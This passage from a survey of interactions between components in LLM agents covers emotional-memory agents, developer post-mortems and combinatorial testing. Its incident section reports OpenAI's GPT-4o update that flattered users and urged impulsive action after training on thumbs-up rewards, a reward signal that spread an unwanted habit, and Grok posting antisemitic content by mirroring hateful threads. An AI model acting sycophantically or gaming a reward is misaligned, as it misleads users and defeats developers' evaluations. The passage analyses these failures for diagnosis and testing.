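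They also tested two kinds of memory, separately and together, on simulated science tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent scored 9.4% with no memory, 20.0% with records of past attempts, 18.9% with rules, and 7.2% with both. The interaction effect was −22.3 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout and +2.1 with Gemma-4-31B. Feedback may not fully explain the Llama-4-Scout result, because the two memories had to share a fixed amount of space in the model's input.

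*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related loop, in which an agent grades its own past answers and uses the grades to help it choose which ones to reuse. An answer that the agent overrated could then become an example for later answers.

### A mood with momentum

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) describes an agent with an explicit mood. The mood is three numbers, but the analysis focuses on one, which runs from negative to positive. After each turn, a program with a fixed word list rates the emotional tone of the exchange. An update rule then adjusts the mood, and the harness describes the new mood in the language model's prompt. The model's reply becomes part of the next exchange to be rated, creating a feedback loop.

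The rule gives the mood momentum, as if it were a moving object. If a is the current mood, b the previous mood, r the latest reading and μ a number from 0 to just under 1, the next mood is:

a′ = a + μ(a − b) + (1 − μ)(r − a)

The μ term continues the last change, and the 1 − μ term pulls the mood towards the reading. Subaharan ran the same 25-turn conversation five times in each of four conditions. The user's messages became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. In the table, a run "recovered" if the mood became positive after its lowest point. Hysteresis measures the gap between the mood's path down and its path back up.

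| Condition | Runs that recovered | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| No stored mood | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0 | 5 of 5 | 4.36 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 6.85 |
| Stored mood, μ = 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 21.19 |

Subaharan writes that this inertia "emerges without modifying the underlying language model". Most of it comes from the update rule and can be reproduced on a pocket calculator, without a language model. Suppose that μ is 0.95, the mood is neutral, and a single reading of −1 is followed only by readings of 0. The mood keeps falling until the sixth turn after the bad reading and stays negative until the fourteenth. It then overshoots and becomes positive, because the rule oscillates with a cycle of about 28 turns, which is longer than the whole conversation.

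The first two rows of the table offer some evidence that the coupling also mattered. With μ at 0, the rule reduces to a′ = r, so the stored mood is the reading from one turn earlier. Apart from that delay, the two conditions differ mainly in whether the mood goes into the prompt. The stored mood dipped and recovered, while the readings in the condition without a stored mood stayed near zero, which suggests that the prompt changed the model's replies enough to affect the readings. However, the hysteresis figures barely varied between runs. Because the model's wording was partly random, they should have varied more if the replies had strongly influenced the readings.

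Subaharan did not run the deciding ablation, which would calculate the mood as usual but leave it out of the prompt. If the curves stayed the same, the coupling would have contributed nothing to them. The results also cover only the mood variable, so they don't show whether the replies seemed moodier to a reader. An informal check with fixed moods did find differences in tone, so the prompt could at least influence the replies.

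### PsychoAgent and emotional memory

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores each important event twice, as a factual record and as an emotional interpretation with a salience between 0 and 1. One language model, the controller, decides what the agent says and does. To choose emotional memories for the controller's input, the system finds the 30 closest in meaning to the current situation and keeps the 10 with the highest salience. The controller also proposes changes to the agent's emotional scores, which range from 0 to 10, and the system applies one-tenth of each change.

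The controlled experiment tested which memories the system retrieved in three scenarios. In one, a teacher called Sara finds an unpaid electricity bill that her husband Bob calls no big deal. Each scenario had 36 emotional memories, ten of which the researchers had marked in advance as critical to the conflict. The full system, which also ranked memories by salience, retrieved an average of 9.3 of the ten, while a version that ranked them only by meaning retrieved 5.0. Nothing else differed between the two versions, so the salience ranking caused the improvement.

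But the retrieval rule and the researchers' labels almost guaranteed this result. In Sara's scenario, the ten critical memories are also the ten to which the researchers had assigned the highest salience by hand. The search by meaning removes only six of the 36 memories. If it removed six at random, the salience ranking would still retrieve 8.3 of the ten critical ones on average. The effect on the agent's behaviour is less certain. Five people rated 27 replies without knowing which version had produced them. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5 and the version without salience ranking averaged 4.62, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

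PsychoAgent's more lifelike behaviour appeared in a simulation of three days in Sara's family. Her stress score rose from 3.0 to about 8.1. When the family was then prompted to reflect on the conflict, the average salience of her negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while Bob's hardly changed.

Sara's rising stress resembles the distress loop, but the connection is less direct because her stress score is not part of the rule that ranks her memories. If there is a loop, it passes through the controller, which can read and revise both the scores and the memories. The scores don't decay automatically, so Sara stays stressed until the controller proposes a reduction. The update rule explains why her stress lasted, but not why the controller kept raising it. Her painful memories may have influenced the controller, or it may simply have continued a story about a family quarrel in the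 usual way. Amanlou and colleagues acknowledge that their record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A factorial experiment could help show whether the proposed increases in Sara's stress came from the language model or from the coupling between the salience ranking and her stress score. It would repeat the three days with the ranking on or off, and with the stress score in the controller's input either changing normally or fixed at 3.0. The researchers would still record the changes the controller proposed. If it kept proposing higher stress with the ranking off and the score fixed, the language model would be the likely source. If it did so only with the ranking on and the score changing, the coupling would be the likely source. The researchers did not run this experiment, although they say their logs would support such reruns. They recommend limiting repeated retrieval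 and letting unsupported salience decay, to prevent "rumination-like repetition".

*Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?* (2026) suggests a more detailed way to locate faults in emotional memory. It divides the process into finding the right event, recovering the emotion that went with it, and expressing that emotion. Experimenters can then supply the correct result for one stage and see whether the rest works.

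### Auri, a companion with a daily life

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, tested a companion called Auri on a messaging app. Auri has scores for energy, pleasantness of mood and excitement, along with 12 motives such as curiosity. The scores and motives determine which imaginary activity it does next, such as studying or going to a concert, and low energy makes rest more likely. Each activity then changes the scores, and users' responses also affect Auri's memory and mood. The harness adds labels such as "tired" to the prompt of the language model that writes Auri's messages and diary entries. A compulsory rest each night restores Auri's energy and emotional balance, so a runaway mood would be able to build up for only a day.

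The paper reports two separate studies, one of 14 days with 54 people and one of 7 days with 42 others, and describes them together as a 21-day study. In the longer study, one group used the full version of Auri for both weeks. Three other groups each spent the first week without one part of Auri (its emotions, its activities or its multimedia features) and then received the full version. Users rated how their mood changed after talking to Auri, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The table leaves out the group without multimedia features.

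| Missing in week 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.17 | 3.83 | +0.66 |
| Emotions | 3.20 | 3.93 | +0.73 |
| Activities | 3.60 | 3.53 | −0.07 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that restoring the emotions may have improved users' moods. But the first group improved almost as much with no change to the software, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as getting used to Auri. Ratings of how appropriate Auri's responses were support the suggestion slightly better, since they rose by 0.40 on a four-point scale when the emotions returned, compared with 0.17 in the first group.

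In the shorter study, people used the full version for five days and a simpler chatbot for two, in either order. The simpler chatbot remembered facts but had no emotions or activities. Users rated the full version's effect on their mood at 3.67 and the chatbot's at 3.24. The difference may reflect the combined benefit of emotions and activities, but the unequal periods make the comparison less reliable. Testing whether emotions and activities interact would require a group with neither component in the longer study, alongside the groups that lacked one.

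The most lifelike behaviour was Auri's apparent regret and hesitation, which one user took as a sign that Auri was taking them seriously. A tired tone follows directly from the energy score and the label in the prompt, but Auri has no score for regret. A language model can easily write a regretful sentence if its input mentions something that went badly, so the memory and the generator may be enough to explain the regret. A low mood might also make such sentences more likely, and that effect would come from the coupling between components.

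The published results can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover users' impressions and don't include a count of regretful messages. A suitable ablation, which Qin and colleagues don't report, would rerun the saved inputs that led to regretful messages without the mood labels, without the memories, and without either. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading could then count the expressions of regret.

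### The Concurrent Modular Agent

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claims of emergence. The team installed their system on ALTER3, a humanoid robot with about 20 components that run at the same time without a central controller. Many of the components are language models with different prompts. Some describe the camera's view or predict what visitors will do. Three others, called Magi, talk among themselves. The components communicate mainly through a shared memory that they write to and read from. One uses the 20 latest memories to update the robot's autobiography, and another rewrites the prompts of important components.

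The robot ALTER3 talked to visitors at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale for about 14 hours. Maruyama and colleagues report "emerging personality traits" and coherent changes between modes of activity. They suggest that self-awareness may arise from the organised interaction of simpler processes. Their evidence is a chart of when each component was active and samples of what the components wrote. They did not measure personality or coherence, remove any components, or compare the robot with a simpler system.

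The published prompts explain some of the behaviour. The robot changed modes because a language model was prompted to say whether each of several components should be active, given the robot's memories. The sample prompt for the Magi includes "Your personality is very dark and pessimistic", so a gloomy inner voice is unsurprising. In one sample, a Magi component generates a complaint that thinking is tiring and a proposal to juggle flaming torches to keep the visitors' attention. The autobiography later includes this suggestion and an estimate of the risk. That continuity came from the coupling, but the designers built the shared memory to provide it.

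A personality that belongs to the whole robot would be more interesting, but that too might come from the language model. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models the same harness, with a memory and no task. Each agent ran for ten cycles, with its output from one cycle becoming its input for the next. The agents invented projects and worked on them in all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, while in all three runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 they wrote philosophical reflections on their own nature.

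Since the harness was the same, the difference came from the models. Szeider did not test the models without the memory or the self-feedback, so these components may have been necessary. But the Opus runs show that an agent can write at length about its identity with far fewer components than ALTER3 has.

ALTER3's personality was also partly expected. *From Text to Motion* (2023), an earlier paper about the same robot, suggested that a personality might emerge from a shared memory. Recording an expectation in advance is good practice, as Cariani's earlier suggestion implies, but this one was too vague for any particular result to contradict.

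A better test would record what the robot saw and heard during one day and give the recording to three systems: the complete robot, a version in which each component read only its own memories, and a single language model that wrote the autobiography. Readers would then judge, without knowing the source, whether each system's texts from different hours seemed to come from the same personality. If only the complete robot's texts did, the coupling between its components would be responsible. If the personality also persisted when the language model was changed, and no shorter explanation accounted for it, it could count as a residual pattern. Maruyama and colleagues ran none of these comparisons.

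Similar tests are practical. *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot system with five language-model components. The researchers replaced one component at a time with a short instruction to another component. When they replaced the planner, the success rate fell from 68% to 45%.

*Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shares a co-author, Takashi Ikegami, with the Concurrent Modular Agent. The researchers gave some simulated people memories from another task, then tested them for common biases in judgement. Several biases changed compared with simulated people who started without those memories. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave simulated share traders news of coming tariffs, then a memory containing research on tariffs, then a tool for reading daily news. For one share, the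 ratio of buying to selling fell from 0.99 to 0.51 with the tariff news, rose to 0.62 with the memory, and fell to 0.44 with the tool. The components were added in only one order, so the rise from 0.51 to 0.62 shows the memory's effect on traders who already knew about the tariffs, and the effect might have been different on traders who did not.

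## Incident reports and failure records from deployed AI systems

After a widely used AI product misbehaves, its developer sometimes publishes a post-mortem, a report on what went wrong and how the company fixed it. Post-mortems describe products in which updates and components combine in ways that no experimenter planned. They are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, because the developers work out what happened afterwards and have a reputation to protect.

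### The flattering ChatGPT update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff recognised the problem by Sunday. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

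To make an update like this, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and each has a weight. Engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it before launch.

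The April changes included better use of user feedback, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The only change it describes in any detail is an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

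Memory's role is less certain. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. Memory could have contributed through the change to training or through the notes that ChatGPT adds to the model's input during a conversation, and OpenAI doesn't distinguish between the two.

The new model went through four kinds of review:

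| Review | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model's behaviour feels right in use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus sensitive topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
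| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews measured sycophancy. The trial was especially unlikely to reveal it, because a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI launched the model because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

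OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, so this was not an unstated requirement under the working classification. However, the company had no launch test for it.

### One bad reward or several changes together

OpenAI's account is compatible with a simpler explanation, that the thumbs signal alone would have made the model sycophantic. The separate tests can't rule this out. If the launch process had no measure of sycophancy, "beneficial" probably meant beneficial on what OpenAI did measure, and a change could have passed while making the model more flattering.

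A combination of changes could also have caused the flattery. In an invented example, the main reward signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one. A thumbs signal favours the flattering reply by 2 points, and another change to training favours it by 2 more. With either addition alone, the honest reply still scores 1 point higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 1 point higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. The effects on the scores add up without interacting, so the interaction appears only in which reply scores higher. A developer who tested each change separately would have approved both.

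A factorial experiment on the three changes OpenAI names would need eight versions of the model, preferably with several copies of each, all tested for sycophancy in the same way. That is a lot of training for a commercial model. But OpenAI tests its changes separately, so it presumably already had versions with one change each. If one of those was as sycophantic as the released model, the combination wasn't needed to produce the behaviour. If they all behaved like the old model, the combination is the likely cause, although OpenAI's list of changes ends with "among others" and an unnamed change might be responsible.

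Memory is easier to test because a developer can switch it off without retraining the model. OpenAI could give the old and new models the same prompts, with and without users' stored notes, and check whether the notes increase flattery more in the new model than in the old one. Its account includes no such comparison, so the evidence supports little more than the claim that memory may have played a part.

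### Goblins from a single reward

A year later OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and this time it found one main cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which added playful instructions to the system prompt, received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other users.

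The creatures also turned up in conversations without the personality's prompt, so the prompt alone could not explain them. The team compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the creature outputs in 76.2% of the datasets.

The team then found that mentions of the creatures rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The training and the prompt therefore hardly interacted on the multiplicative scale described at the start, but they did interact on an additive scale, because the same proportional rise adds many more mentions where there were more to begin with. OpenAI writes that the wider habit "emerged through transfer" from the Nerdy training, using "emerged" for a behaviour it also explains.

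The habit also persisted after OpenAI removed the component that had encouraged it, because training had already spread it. Some of the model's own outputs became training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. When the company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often, which suggested that the personality was a source. But GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

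Comparing reward scores could also help explain sycophancy. OpenAI could score pairs of honest and flattering replies with the April 2025 reward signals, then check which signals favoured flattery and whether the combined reward did. This would not require training new models.

### Faults that overlapped at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse or less consistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and another corrupted the output of some chips. A third, in a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), disrupted the choice of the next word. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a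 single cause.

Anthropic attributed the decline in output quality to "unrelated bugs" in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Several independent faults can easily look like a single unexplained decline, and a customer who called it emergent would have been looking for a connection that did not exist. Anthropic's explanation also changed while engineers were still investigating, from two faults on 9 September to three by 17 September.

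Although the faults were unrelated, at least two of them each involved an interaction. According to a condensed copy of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Engineers then made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. The change would presumably have been harmless if the routing had been correct, and the routing fault might have stayed small without the change.

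The history of the compiler fault began in December 2024, when engineers added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped a token (a word or piece of a word) that the model should have considered. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and that bug began to affect replies. This resembles the Linux faults that appear when someone disables a feature. The bug's symptoms varied with which operations ran before and after it, and with whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

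Anthropic had a similar problem with its coding agent, Claude Code, in spring 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a pause | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
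| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

By these dates, the first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began after Anthropic had dealt with both. All three acting together therefore can't explain the complaints as a whole. Each change affected different users at different times, which Anthropic says made the combined effect look like a broad, inconsistent decline.

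The second change had a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. The bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model worked with less and less of that record. The repeated deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored copies of the conversation. Anthropic believes this caused separate complaints from users that their usage allowances were running out too fast.

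Anthropic locates this bug "at the intersection of" three components: the part of Claude Code that manages the model's input, the interface that receives its requests, and the model's extended reasoning. Under the working classification, it looks more like a defect in one of them, because Claude Code kept requesting the deletion and the other two handled what they received. A real interaction did help the bug escape notice, though. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also got past code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

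The third change is the only one that Anthropic explicitly describes as acting in combination with others. It added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no problem in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider range of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic concludes that the line hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes".

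The published result supports only part of that conclusion. Removing the line from the new prompt shows what it did there. To show that the other changes mattered, engineers would also have to add the line to the old prompt and find a smaller drop. The reported drop is also small for an agent test, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score can vary by several points between runs. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models, but Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the evaluation.

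### Three explanations for Grok's posts

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, published antisemitic posts, some praising Hitler. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update on 7 July to code that Grok depended on brought back old instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use, and they remained active for 16 hours.

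xAI says it then ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025), a programmer who reproduced the statement on his blog, lists three. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

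This is a plausible interaction between an instruction and the text other people supply. "Reflect the tone of the post" is harmless in a thread about gardening but could do harm in a hateful one. However, the statement lists the lines without giving the results of the ablations, so readers can't tell whether one line was enough or all three were needed. Testing every combination of the three lines in both a friendly and a hateful thread would take 16 conditions.

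The company's representatives also disagreed about which component was at fault. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying language model. On 12 July, however, Elon Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes him blaming "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Three days earlier, as Engadget also reports, Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the responsibility on users.

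All three explanations could be correct. If the worst posts required a hateful thread, an instruction to imitate it, and a model that would comply, then removing any one of these would have prevented them, and the question of which was to blame has no technical answer. Giving the same instructions and threads to a different model would show how much the posts depended on Grok's own model. The difference could be large, as it was between the Claude models that Wang and colleagues tested with pairs of skills.

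xAI may also have had a commercial reason to prefer the first explanation. It launched a new model, Grok 4, within days of the posts, and an old instruction that somebody has already deleted is less worrying to customers than a fault in how the company trains its models. Developers know far more about their products than outsiders do, but they also choose which findings to publish, and few people outside the company can repeat the ablations.

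### Reports from 21 multi-agent projects

Companies mostly write post-mortems about failures that customers have already noticed. Public issue trackers, where software developers report and discuss faults, contain many more ordinary cases. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 popular open-source projects for building teams of AI agents and kept the 944 that concerned problems with several agents.

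A language model screened the reports first and passed 2,335, which one researcher then checked by hand. In a trial on 500 reports, two researchers working independently agreed closely on which were relevant, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.82. The language model agreed with their final decisions on 90.4% of the reports, but that figure overstates how well it found relevant reports, because most were clearly irrelevant. The totals imply that it missed 20 of the 102 relevant reports.

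If the trial's rate of 102 relevant reports in 500 held across the full collection, there would be about 4,700 relevant reports, roughly five times as many as the researchers kept. Either the final selection was much stricter than the trial, or it missed many relevant reports.

The researchers sorted the 944 reports into 17 categories, of which these were the largest:

| Category | Share of reports |
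|---|---|
| Coordinating agents and running their tasks in order | 22.0% |
| Memory and state | 14.7% |
| Requests for new features | 13.2% |
| Faulty implementation | 10.6% |
| Tools | 9.2% |
| Integration with other software | 6.7% |
| Eleven smaller categories | 23.6% |

Rehman and colleagues conclude that most problems in the largest category come from weak coordination between agents rather than the limits of individual agents. The most common type, with 62 reports, was a failure to coordinate or hand over work. Among the memory faults, the most common was one agent losing information that another had supplied. This fits experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues and by Paliskara and colleagues, in which teams of models did badly although the same models did better alone.

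The categories don't record whether a fault lay inside one component or between two, so any estimate of the share at component boundaries depends on how one sorts them. Feature requests and documentation complaints aren't failures, and excluding them leaves 84% of the reports. If only the integration, communication and compatibility categories count as boundary faults, they make up about 13% of those reports. If coordination, memory and tools count as well, the share is 67%. The true share is probably between these figures, because some memory and tool faults would also occur with a single component.

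### Faults without a category

Several of the reports describe clear feature interactions, but none of the 17 categories is for interactions. In one project, attached files stopped reaching the agents' tools when a developer turned on streaming, which displays a reply while the model is still writing it. Rehman and colleagues classify this as faulty implementation, specifically an error in passing parameters. In another project, the program added the agents' roles to the name of a memory store, and the name became too long for the storage system to accept. Rehman and colleagues attribute this fault to a memory problem. Both labels are reasonable, but counting labels would not reveal either interaction.

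Similar faults can also end up in different categories. Anthropic's interface required messages to alternate between a user and an assistant, and it rejected messages from a chain of agents, which counts as a model issue. An IBM service also rejected another project's messages because of their order, but that counts as a compatibility issue. In a third case, a manager agent sent structured data to a tool that expected plain text. Rehman and colleagues use this report as an example of a coordination problem in one place and a tool problem in another.

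It is hard to know how common such overlaps are. The kappa of 0.82 measures agreement about which reports were relevant, not about their categories. One researcher assigned the categories and others reviewed them, settling 29 disagreements about issue categories and 24 about cause categories. Two people sorting the reports independently might have disagreed more often.

The researchers also could identify a cause for only 57.2% of the 944 reports, because some discussions were too vague and some projects closed old reports automatically. They found 540 causes. The largest group, at 29.4%, was problems in the workflow. But 57.2% of 944 is also 540, which implies that each of these reports received exactly one cause, even though the rules allowed several. A list with one cause per report can't show that a failure needed two causes at once, such as the lost files, which required both an attachment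 and streaming.

Other writers start from the interactions and classify them separately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations that run teams of agents, describes six kinds of failure, including agents that reinforce each other's errors and agents that share a weakness because they use similar models. It calls the results of interactions between agents "emergent behaviours". It doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurs.

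Some of what Reid and colleagues call emergent also appears in the project reports. One of their six kinds is a communication failure, in which agents misinterpret each other, lose information or get stuck in a conversational loop. Rehman and colleagues' collection includes a report of agents that repeated their tasks in a loop, while the component that was supposed to combine the results never ran. They class this as an infinite loop, a type of fault they attribute to missing stopping rules, weak control or poor coordination. It may well count as emergent under Reid and colleagues' definition, but a list of likely causes is more useful to a developer than that label.

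### Locating the fault with another model

Developers increasingly ask language models to help with this search. After fixing the deletion bug in Claude Code, Anthropic gave the faulty code changes to two of its models to see whether either would have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when also given the code from the other relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because it concerns one bug that the engineers already understood, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the models flagged sound code as faulty.

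The extra repositories may matter more than the choice of model. A reviewer who sees only the changed lines is unlikely to notice a conflict with code stored elsewhere, and Anthropic has since begun to give its automated reviewer access to more repositories. Reading code is also easier than predicting behaviour. When Lu and colleagues asked models to predict a team's result without one of its agents, the models were often wrong. A model's opinion about which component caused a failure is therefore best treated as a suggestion about what to remove or replace first.

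## Testing combinations before release

A configuration is one choice of which components are on and which are off. Five on/off components allow only 32 configurations, and Liu ran all of them. Ten components allow 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million, so developers who want to find interactions before release have to choose which configurations to test.

### Inspecting pairs on paper

The easiest way to start is with a matrix that lists every component along both sides. Ten components form 45 pairs, plus ten cells on the diagonal where a component meets a copy of itself, as when Bob's e-mail agent writes to Alice's. For each cell, someone who knows both components looks for shared data, shared resources, conflicting goals and cases where the order of execution matters. The table gives an invented example of each for an assistant.

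| What to look for | Pair | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Calendar and e-mail | Event titles end up in messages to colleagues |
| Shared resource | Memory and web search | Long search results push stored notes out of the model's input |
| Conflicting goals | Planner and spending limit | One adds steps to be thorough, and the other cuts them to save money |
| Order of execution | Memory and output filter | The memory stores a reply before the filter blocks it, so the blocked text returns the next day |

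Kästner and colleagues write that this kind of inspection is common in practice and often finds possible interactions even without formal specifications. Inspecting all 55 cells at 15 minutes each takes about 14 hours. A person can rule out many pairs quickly, which leaves fewer to test later.

Inspection finds only the faults that inspectors think of. It may miss faults that need three components, and a diagram can't show how a language generator will respond to a particular mixture of text. Checking components in pairs also reveals little about longer sequences of actions. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method in which a language model lists ways that a chain of tool calls could go wrong. A search may return several matches and the agent may silently pick one, so the calendar agent could send a medical appointment to the wrong Sam. An action may use a value that was right three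 steps earlier, or the agent may never check whether an action worked. The listed faults are guesses, so developers have to run the tests to find out which ones occur.

### Invariant tests

An invariant test is a check that comes with one component and must pass whatever else is installed. For example, the weather plugin's test checks that a weather tag always becomes a forecast. The component's author can write the test without knowing which other components people will install. For a trained component, Kästner and colleagues suggest checking that its accuracy on a set of examples stays high in every combination.

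Yan and colleagues tested something close to this on skills for coding agents. They extracted each skill's "core functions" from its text. These are requirements that a capable model wouldn't meet without the skill and that can be checked in the output, such as the "checkpoint" skill's ban on committing work. Before running anything, they chose up to three core functions per task. They then ran each skill alone, with a similar skill, and with an unrelated one, on three Claude models.

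Adding a similar skill didn't lower task completion, but the share of runs in which agents used the original skill fell by 19.9 percentage points. Adding an unrelated skill reduced the original skill's use by 5.9 points, so some of the loss came from having any second skill. With the similar skill, the average loss in core functions fulfilled was small, at 2.6 points, or 5.6 points counting only functions that the similar skill didn't also require.

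The tests also suggested a fix, because in 97% of the runs in which the agent opened the similar skill first, it had not yet changed any files. The researchers added a program that blocked the agent from reading that skill first, and the agent then switched to the intended skill in 96% of cases. The full set of experiments cost about $5,550, or roughly a dollar per run. A developer who already has the checks and wants to test one new skill would need far fewer runs.

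An invariant test checks only what its author wrote down. The calendar agent's e-mail tool could have a test that every message reaches the right people, and that test would still pass when the agent leaked the appointment. Two components can also have tests that can't both pass, as tests for call waiting and call forwarding would show. Finding such a conflict is useful, but someone still has to decide which test should take priority.

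### Six configurations for ten components

A covering array is a short list of configurations that contains every pair of settings at least once. Two components have four pairs of settings: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Ten components form 45 pairs, so there are 45 × 4 = 180 pairs of settings to cover. The six configurations below contain them all.

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
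|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| E-mail | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Web search | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| File storage | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| Planner | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Reflection | off | on | off | off | on | on |
| Skills | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Age estimate | off | off | on | on | off | on |
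| Output filter | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| Memory | off | off | off | on | on | on |

Every component is off in configuration 1. Each component is on in three of the other five configurations, and no two components are on in the same three. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so ten components use all of them.

To see why this works, take any two components:

- Both are off in configuration 1.
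- Both are on somewhere, because two choices of three from only five configurations must overlap.
- Each is on somewhere without the other, because the two choices are the same size but not identical, so each includes a configuration that the other lacks.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes this construction and the proof that no shorter list will do. Five configurations can cover at most four components, six can cover at most ten, and seven at most fifteen. Covering larger groups of settings takes more configurations. The table gives the smallest number for ten components, or a range that contains it.

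| Settings covered | Configurations needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every triple | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every group of five | 48 to 56 |
| Every group of six | 96 to 116 |
| All ten | 1,024 |

The main reason to expect short lists of tests to find real faults is that failures in ordinary software have seldom needed more than a few conditions. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) cites studies suggesting that covering groups of four to six conditions can come close to exhaustive testing in some cases. Developers can generate the lists with programs such as ACTS and PICT, both named in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). The paper also allows for constraints that rule out impossible combinations, such as an agent that has an e-mail tool but no network access.

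### What the six configurations miss

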